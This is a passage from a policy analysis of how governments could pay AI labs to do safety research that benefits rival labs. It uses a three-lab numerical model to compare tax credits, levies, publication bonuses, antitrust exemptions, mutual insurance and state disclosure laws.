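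The proofs use specially built cases. One of them suggests that the danger is greatest when reactions barely fade as they pass through the network, as in a ring where each player responds almost one for one to the next. In the three-lab example, reactions fade quickly. Suppose B expects A to do 6 units of work, but A does only 5. B plans for a loss of 12.3 and ends up with 14.1. Had B predicted A's choice correctly, it would have done slightly more work, but its loss would still have been almost 14.1, so its mistake adds very little to the loss.

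### When labs can relabel their spending

A lab can collect a safety subsidy without doing more safety work by relabelling other work. It could classify a project to improve how well a model follows instructions as safety research, or assign the safety team a larger share of the cost of shared chips. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among several uses. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder.

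Tax breaks for ordinary research show how large the problem can be. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a programme that, from 2008, cut a company's tax rate from 25% to 15% if its research spending passed a threshold of 3% to 6% of sales, depending on the company's size. Many companies reported spending just above their threshold. Their other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same point, which suggests that they had relabelled some of those expenses as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending.

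If lab A inflated its reports to the same extent, it would claim 8.8 units of safety work for the 6.67 it actually did. With h = 0, the government's bill would rise from 22.2 to 29.3 without making anyone safer. If the lab relabelled capability research as safety work, the result could be worse than wasted money, because the government would be helping to fund a faster race.

Chen and colleagues find that a threshold can be better value than a credit for every unit of research when companies can easily relabel other spending as research. Inspectors can concentrate on the companies that claim to have passed the threshold instead of checking everyone. When relabelling is difficult, the ordinary credit works better. A threshold is less useful for AI safety, because inspectors would have only a few labs to check anyway, and it would give labs no reason to do more once they had passed it.

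Requiring labs to publish their safety research is another way to discourage relabelling. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that each leading lab spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. The minimum might start at 5% and later rise to 25%. Auditors would mainly check that the lab had published the work, so they would rarely need to decide whether it counted as safety or capability research. A lab that used this computing power for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals.

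The rule might lead a lab to keep its newest code and methods out of experiments that it has to publish, which would make the research less relevant to its real systems. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve exceptions. Any capability research that labs did publish would still speed up their rivals.

Among the rules tested in Gan's model, a share fixed before anyone knows how productive safety research will be does almost as well as one chosen once that is known. This no longer holds if safety research also advances capability, which is also when labs can most easily relabel their spending.

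### Paying for results

If the government paid for results instead of inputs such as staff time and computing power, a lab would gain nothing by relabelling its inputs as safety spending. This could work for everyday errors, such as a chatbot inventing facts, because testers can measure how often they happen.

Paying labs for clean records works badly for rare catastrophes. If a lab halves its yearly chance of causing one from 1% to 0.5%, its chance of a clean year rises only from 99% to 99.5%. A prize of 100 for each clean year would therefore pay the lab an average of only 0.5 more a year for this improvement.

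The AI Futures Project suggests judging risk in advance. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's plans, and the government would set a limit, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company would benefit from anything that lowered the estimate, including a safer but more expensive design. But the assessors would have to make subjective judgements under pressure from the companies, and short-term estimates might barely reflect research that becomes useful years later.

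Paying for results at each lab also leaves out spillovers, so the government would have to pay separately for work that other labs use.

### When labs can refuse to take part

The levy of 2.78 looked acceptable to B and C earlier because each gained 2.95 from A's extra work. That comparison assumed that A would do no extra work without the levy. If B alone refuses to pay, A and C can still make a smaller deal, and B can use half of whatever A does. Refusing reduces B's loss from 13.9 to 12.5, the same reduction it would get by claiming not to use A's work.

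Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, study this problem for computer security, where one user's precautions also protect others. They look for taxes and rewards that lead everyone to make the best choice for the group, give nobody a reason to leave while the others stay (voluntary participation), and do not require the organiser to add money (a balanced budget).

The Pivotal mechanism ensures that users participate. Each user pays what its joining costs the others, or receives what it saves them. When B joins in the three-lab example, A does more work to help it. This costs A more than it saves C, so B pays the difference.

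The Externality mechanism balances the budget. Each user proposes how much everybody should invest and what everybody should pay. The users then carry out the average of the proposed investments. Each user's prices come from other users' proposals, so nobody can lower its own price by bidding low. In equilibrium, these prices are the Lindahl prices described earlier.

With h = 0, both mechanisms lead A to do the correct 6.67 units:

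| | A receives | B and C each pay | Cost to taxpayers | B's loss, including payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier levy | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 13.9 |
| Externality mechanism | 22.2 | 11.1 | 0 | 22.2 |
| Pivotal mechanism | 5.9 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 11.8 |

B would lose 12.5 by staying out, so it would join only under the Pivotal mechanism, which needs public money.

No better-designed tax could remove the conflict in this example. A needs at least 2.78 to make up for its extra work, but B and C would each pay at most 1.35, or 2.69 together, to keep the other labs from going on without them.

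Naghizadeh and Liu prove that no system of taxes can guarantee the best investments, voluntary participation and a balanced budget in every network. One of their counterexamples is a star, in which a central user's investment protects everyone else. If each user's risk falls exponentially with its protection, their conditions imply a shortfall of at least

c (ln N − 1)

where c is the cost of a unit of investment and N is the number of users. The budget fails to balance as soon as there are three users. With ten, the shortfall is 1.3c. In a large group, the central user would invest almost as much if any one of the others left, so none of them will pay much to stay.

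All three goals can sometimes be met together. Users who depend more on others' investments than on their own can agree to protect each other, as long as anyone who left would have to start investing alone. When everyone depended heavily on a single user, neither mechanism met all three goals.

Labs that refuse to pay would decide differently if refusing cut them off from other labs' safety work. If B lost access to A's work by staying out, it would lose 25, so even the Externality mechanism's price of 11.1 would be worth paying. A group could withhold test results or incident reports that its members share, but not published papers. Carrying out the threat would also be dangerous, because it would make B's systems less safe.

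A government can also make participation compulsory. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, is voluntary. According to Gan, it commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties.

### Simple rules that need less information

A government that does not know the links could let labs reveal some of them by paying extra for published work. Suppose that, in the three-lab example, A publishes its safety work while B and C keep theirs private. If h = 1, and the government pays a basic rate of 2 for all safety work plus an extra 4 for published work, then A receives 6 while B and C receive 2 each. These are the correct subsidies, and the government did not have to identify A in advance.

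Simpler versions do less well, but need fewer checks:

| Share of the possible gain | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rate for all safety work | 36% | 80% | 90% |
| Best rate for published work only | 100% | 85% | 79% |
| Basic rate plus extra for published work | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If spending is hard to verify, paying only for published work is the most reliable choice, because auditors can read the papers instead of inspecting private budgets. It becomes less attractive as the public's stake grows, since it gives B and C no reason to make their own systems safer. With h = 4, the government would do better to pay for all safety work, if it could limit relabelling.

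The extra rate does not have to be exact. With h = 1, a rate of 2 instead of 4 would still achieve 91% of the possible gain, although a rate of 8 would achieve only 66%.

Paying for papers that nobody can use would be a more serious mistake. If B and C collected the extra 4 for worthless publications, the gain would fall to 39%. The government could reduce this risk by holding back part of the payment until another lab or an independent tester had used the work. But if B and C responded by publishing research that the other labs could use as easily as A's, everyone would benefit. With h = 0 and a rate of 3.33 for published work, total loss would fall from 50 to 31.5.

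The government should pay these subsidies from general taxation so that labs don't refuse them. A lab that refused would give up money without avoiding any charge. If the government wanted the labs to cover the cost, it would have to charge a compulsory levy, whether or not a lab claimed the subsidy or admitted using its rivals' work.

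## Which taxes, credits and rules could put this into practice?

A government could subsidise safety work through a tax credit, which lets a company subtract part of its spending from its tax bill. The credit could have a basic rate for all safety work and a higher rate for published work. As of late 2026, no government appears to have enacted a credit for AI safety research. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists recent American tax measures and proposals, including a Virginia tax on data centres' electricity use, but no safety credit.

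General research credits may already cover some safety work. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*, a Congressional Research Service report, estimates that the American credit refunds an average of 8.2% of the cost of extra research. But a general credit makes capability research cheaper too, so it may speed up the race.

### What the main proposals would pay

The proposal closest to the subsidy formula is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The others come from academics. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, combines a research credit with incentives for customers and penalties for unsafe developers. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) adds government contracts, licensing and prizes. Faivre and Cen consider taxes on AI more broadly.

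| Proposal | Payment or charge | Rate | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Credit for safety and security research | 25% | Rising spending and published findings |
| Eyal-Cohen and Arbel | Credit for safety research | Inspired by the credit for rare-disease drugs, now 25% | Verifiable safety spending |
| Arbel | Credit for customers of certified AI services | For example, 10% | How much certified AI they buy |
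| Arbel | Royalties for sharing safety methods | Modest | Which labs use the method |
| Faivre and Cen | Taxes on profits, AI services, or data centres' electricity and water | Ideally the cost of the harm, for a corrective tax | The activity taxed, with possible exemptions for safer systems |

Only the royalties would rise directly with the number of labs that use a lab's work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a tax credit for eight kinds of research, including alignment, security, fairness and data privacy. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with sensitive details removed) and maintain a public policy on how it manages risks. The credit would expire after ten years. According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), the group planned to press Republicans to include it in that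 year's budget package.

The credit could be worth much less than 25%. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the group's proposal with an imaginary developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research. The developer subtracts a quarter of that, $10 million, from its taxable income rather than from its tax bill. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, it saves $2.1 million, or 5.25% of what it spent. In the three-lab example with h = 1, refunding 25% of every lab's safety costs would achieve 49% of the possible gain, while refunding 5.25% would achieve 11%.

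Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of their article, describes their proposal. The government would start with broad categories of spending that it can verify, such as alignment research and tests against attacks, and refine them as the field matures. Customers would get a credit for buying systems that meet recognised safety standards. Companies whose systems caused preventable harm would pay surcharges and might have to repay earlier tax benefits, and the money would fund independent safety research.

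Requiring a lab to repay its subsidy after an accident gives it a reason to make its own systems safe, but could also discourage work that helps others. With h = 1, A's correct subsidy of 6 includes 2 for protecting the public from A's own systems and 4 for making B and C safer. If A's system later caused an accident, B and C would still have benefited from A's research. A government that demanded repayment should therefore reclaim only the 2 that paid for A's own safety.

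Arbel's customer credit would reward labs for safe products, whether they developed the safety methods themselves or took them from a rival. If a lab sold twice as much, its customers would receive twice the credit, even if nobody else could use its research. The credit would also make AI services cheaper, which could increase the reward for winning the race. Arbel suggests updating the certification requirements once or twice a year. If the requirements fell behind new dangers, the government would subsidise sales without making systems safer.

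The taxes that Faivre and Cen discuss mostly address other problems, such as higher electricity bills near data centres and lost payroll taxes. For catastrophic risks from large models, they consider a tax on unusually high profits. This could pay for oversight, but they note that it would not tax any particular dangerous act. They also consider tax exemptions for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks. Labs might then train for the benchmarks, or raise their scores by building a more capable model, since *Safetywashing* found that some safety benchmarks correlate with general capabilities.

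A tax on computing power would be closer to the charge on speed that the racing model supports. It would also make safety experiments more expensive, unless labs could reclaim the tax on computing power used for published safety research.

### A higher credit for work that others can use

Suppose two labs each spend $40 million on safety. One develops a test that all its rivals adopt, and the other adjusts filters that work only on its own products. A flat credit pays both labs the same. It may still be better than nothing, since both labs protect the public from their own systems, but it gives neither a reason to choose projects that help other labs.

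The subsidy formula can be turned into a credit for each lab. If the government refunds a share c_i of lab i's safety costs, the lab pays only 1 − c_i of the cost of its next unit. It therefore stops where

(1 − c_i) x_i = d_i

This matches the planner's choice if the credit is c_i = s_i / x_i, using the corrective subsidy and the planner's amount of work. In the three-lab example, the correct credits are:

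| Public harm (h) | Credit for A | Credit for B and C (each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 80% |

With h = 1, these credits cost the government 32, half as much as the corrective subsidies paid per unit of work, and lead to the same outcome. A credit costs less because each lab's first units of work are cheap, and the government refunds only a share of what they cost. But a credit requires the government to measure costs, which labs can inflate by relabelling other spending as safety work.

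If lab A publishes its safety work and labs B and C do not, the government could offer every lab a 50% credit and raise it to 75% for published work. Countries already pay different rates to different companies. According to EY (2026), Israel's new research credit is 25% to 30% for certain companies in one development area and 3% to 4% for ordinary research companies. Israel's innovation authority has to approve how companies classify their expenses. A safety credit could work in a similar way, with the rate depending on what a lab shares instead of where it is.

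Americans for Responsible Innovation would pay only for research that labs publish. This leaves out B's and C's private work, but it could still be a good use of limited money. With h = 1, a 25% credit for all three labs costs 8.2 and achieves 49% of the possible gain. A 41% credit for published work only would cost the same and achieve 56%.

A higher rate for publication risks spreading capability knowledge too. If each unit of A's published work did harm of 2 in this way, A's correct credit would fall from 75% to 65%. If the harm exceeded about 4.4 per unit, it would outweigh the benefit to other labs, and published work should earn a lower rate than private work.

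For research with a serious risk of misuse, a lab could instead qualify for the higher rate by sharing its results confidentially with other labs or government testers. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests removing sensitive details before publication, which is simpler, but other labs may need those details to use the method.

Arbel would also require labs to license safety methods to everyone on fair and equal terms, in return for modest royalties. The royalties would reward widely used work without the government having to estimate G. But they might deter a second lab from using a safety method, even though its use would add almost no cost for anyone. If a royalty led C to stop using A's work, total loss in the example with h = 1 and no subsidies would rise from 79.7 to 96.1. Paying A from public funds instead would avoid this.

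### Letting labs work together

A government can also change G directly by removing legal obstacles to sharing. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects, but judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Most joint safety work would probably pass this test, but Felstead suggests that fear of an investigation may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

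Congress could build on two existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits and harms of joint research, and limits damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. It does not cover agreements to restrict output, such as a joint pause in development, so Felstead proposes a narrow exception for temporary pauses that respond to specific dangers. A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust rules when they share information about cyber threats, and Congress could extend that exemption to information about dangers from AI models.

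Regulators could act sooner by issuing guidelines that cover safety research. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described arrangements that were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular project in advance, although this takes more effort.

Legal clearance could be valuable even without a subsidy. If it allowed B and C each to use a fifth of the other's unpublished safety work, total loss with h = 1 would fall from 79.7 to 72.4, a reduction equal to 37% of the gain from the full corrective subsidies. But clearance only helps if the law is what stops labs from sharing. A lab that keeps its results secret to stay ahead of its rivals would still need a payment to share them.

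An exception for pauses would let labs agree to slow down together, which a safety subsidy cannot do. Labs could also use the exception as a pretext to delay products or keep prices high. That risk is a reason to require a specific danger and a time limit, as Felstead does, and to have regulators check that the danger is real.

### Funding research outside the labs

The government could pay universities or public institutes to do safety research and publish it. It would not have to persuade a lab to share the results, and the money would not free up a lab's own funds for capability research.

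Suppose an outside institute does one unit of work and each of the three labs can use half of it. With h = 1 and no other policy, total loss falls by 7.8 before counting the cost of the work, even after the labs cut back. The government should be willing to pay up to 7.8 for this first unit. The next unit would cost 5 at lab A and 3.75 at lab B or C, so the institute could be considerably less efficient than the labs and still be worth funding.

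Outside researchers may lack the computing power and access to the newest models that this work needs. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, takes a step towards providing the computing power by setting up a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also support independent researchers through an AI Safety Fund, according to Felstead.

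Public budgets for this kind of work are still small. Faivre and Cen report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology received at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 budget year, including up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They suggest that a tax on the AI industry could provide steadier funding than yearly appropriations. Congress would have to reserve the revenue for this purpose, because otherwise it could spend the money on something else.

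### Making labs insure themselves together

Compulsory insurance could make the labs pay for shared research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that the law require the largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. It favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and would bar labs from meeting the requirement through their own insurance companies. If there were many insurers, each might ignore the benefits of safety research to the others' customers, but a single insurer would save on claims whichever lab became safer.

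In the three-lab example with h = 1, suppose the mutual has to pay for all the harm that the labs' systems do to the public. At the planner's outcome, another unit of A's work would save the mutual 2 on claims against A and 1 each on claims against B and C, so it would be willing to pay A 4 per unit. The correct subsidy is 6, because the extra work also reduces B's and C's own losses by 1 each. As owners of the mutual, B and C might agree to pay for that as well.

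Insurance can also make labs less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. The article lists ways to limit this, such as charging riskier labs more and making each lab pay part of any claim. Both are difficult when nobody has seen the catastrophe before. The mutual would also undervalue prevention if a disaster could cost more than its policies covered. The article's author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market, although the company did not fund the research.

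### What the new disclosure laws reveal

A government would need figures on safety spending to set any of these rates, and the new American state laws do little to provide them. California's SB 53 places its main requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators with each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. But they do not have to disclose how much money, staff time or computing power they spend on safety, and they can remove trade secrets from what they publish.

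New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) reports that large developers will have to give the state details such as their office addresses and, if privately held, the names of anyone who owns at least 5%. These details would help the state identify who has to comply, but would not show what developers spend on safety.

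Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits every year from 2028. Auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls for doing so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary. Neither law firm mentions an audit of safety spending.

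The laws could still help a government estimate G. A rival can learn from a published framework, and researchers can compare successive frameworks and model reports to see when one lab adopts another's method. To set a credit or a minimum safety share, though, a government would also need confidential figures on each lab's safety staff and computing power, and on how much of its safety work it publishes. The auditors in Illinois could check these figures while examining the company, but the state would probably have to change the law to require it.

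### When the other labs are abroad

A national government may not count benefits to foreign labs. If lab C is in another country, A's government drops C's term from the formula:

s_A = h d_A + (1 + h) × 0.5 d_B

It then pays A too little from the world's point of view. The mistake grows if B is abroad as well. The next table assumes that h = 1 and that every government applies the formula to its own labs only:

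| Where the labs are | Subsidy for A | Total loss worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| All in one country | 6 | 60 |
| A and B in one country, C in another | 4.7 | 60.7 |
| Each in a different country | 3.3 | 63.0 |

The loss is modest here because every government still has a reason to protect the public from its own labs. If the other governments did nothing and A's government ignored both foreign labs, total loss would be 66.7. If h were 0 and each lab were in a different country, no government would pay anything, and the world would lose the whole gain from the corrective subsidies.

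Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so an American subsidy could account for most of the links between the labs that publish the most safety research. It would leave out the benefits to Chinese and European labs, including those that publish little but could use what they read.

Even a government that cares only about its own citizens should count some of these benefits, because an accident involving a foreign system could harm people at home. But politicians may prefer to deny a rival country any help. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel present their credit partly as a way to win the AI race against China. A government with that aim might pay for safety research only if domestic labs kept it among themselves, which would leave foreign systems more dangerous.

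Governments could share the cost instead. At the best outcome for the world with h = 1, each extra unit of A's work is worth 2 to C's country. If C's government paid that 2 and A's government paid the remaining 4, A would receive its correct subsidy of 6. But each government would be tempted to let the other pay, just as labs are tempted to let other labs pay for safety research.

Companies can avoid higher taxes by moving computing or profits to countries with lower ones. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxing what customers buy would limit this, since customers are less likely to move. Arbel's customer credit would also give foreign labs an incentive to meet American safety standards in order to sell in the United States. Arbel notes that foreign appliance and car makers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

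### Objections to paying labs

Arbel defends safety credits against the objection that some of the world's richest companies do not need public money, arguing that a credit is meant to change what companies spend their next dollar on. Drug companies could already afford to study rare diseases, but the 1983 Orphan Drug Act gave them a reason to do so, and regulators approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases in the following decades. Arbel's example from AI is OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, by Arbel's account, gave it only 1% to 2%. A modest credit might not have changed that decision, since the team was competing for computing power with products that could earn far more.

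The full credits in the three-lab example cost the government 32 and lower total loss by 19.7 when h = 1. Most of the 32 is a transfer, but if raising each unit of tax cost the economy an extra 0.3, society would lose 9.6, about half of the gain. A government with more urgent uses for the money might reasonably choose a smaller credit.

A more serious objection is that much of the money would pay for work that labs would do anyway. With a 25% credit in the example, this would be true of 77% of A's payment. Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to prevent this by requiring labs to spend more than in the previous year. But Haykel's example applies the 25% to the whole $40 million. A lab that had spent $39 million the year before would therefore get a credit on all $40 million, while one that had spent $41 million would get nothing.

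Paying only for the increase over the previous year would give labs little reason to spend more. A lab that spent an extra $1 million this year would earn $250,000, but its baseline for next year would rise by $1 million, which would cost it $250,000 of next year's credit. At an interest rate of 10%, the lab would gain only about $23,000. The Congressional Research Service finds that attempts to limit the general American research credit to extra research have not worked, and that the credit targets extra research no better than a flat credit would. A better baseline for a safety credit would be each lab's spending before the government announced the policy, because the lab could no longer change it. New labs would need a different baseline, perhaps one that depends on their size.

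Arbel also doubts that labs would try hard to pass off capability research as safety work, because they already have strong reasons to fund capability research and mislabelling it would risk their reputations. But Chen and colleagues found relabelling in Chinese tax records, which is a reason for more caution.

Finally, subsidies could strengthen the largest labs. A tax credit is worth nothing to a loss-making company that owes no tax, unless the government pays it in cash or lets the company sell it. Haykel suggests both options. The proposal also covers only developers of the most advanced models, so it would exclude independent researchers whose work every lab could use. A government could offer these researchers grants on the same terms, paying more for results that others adopt.

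Faivre and Cen warn that large AI companies could also lobby for narrow taxes, generous exemptions and favourable definitions. Companies would have an especially strong incentive to lobby over rates set for individual labs. It would be harder to skew a rule in one company's favour if it paid the same higher rate to anyone who published usable safety research, even if the largest labs still collected most of the money.
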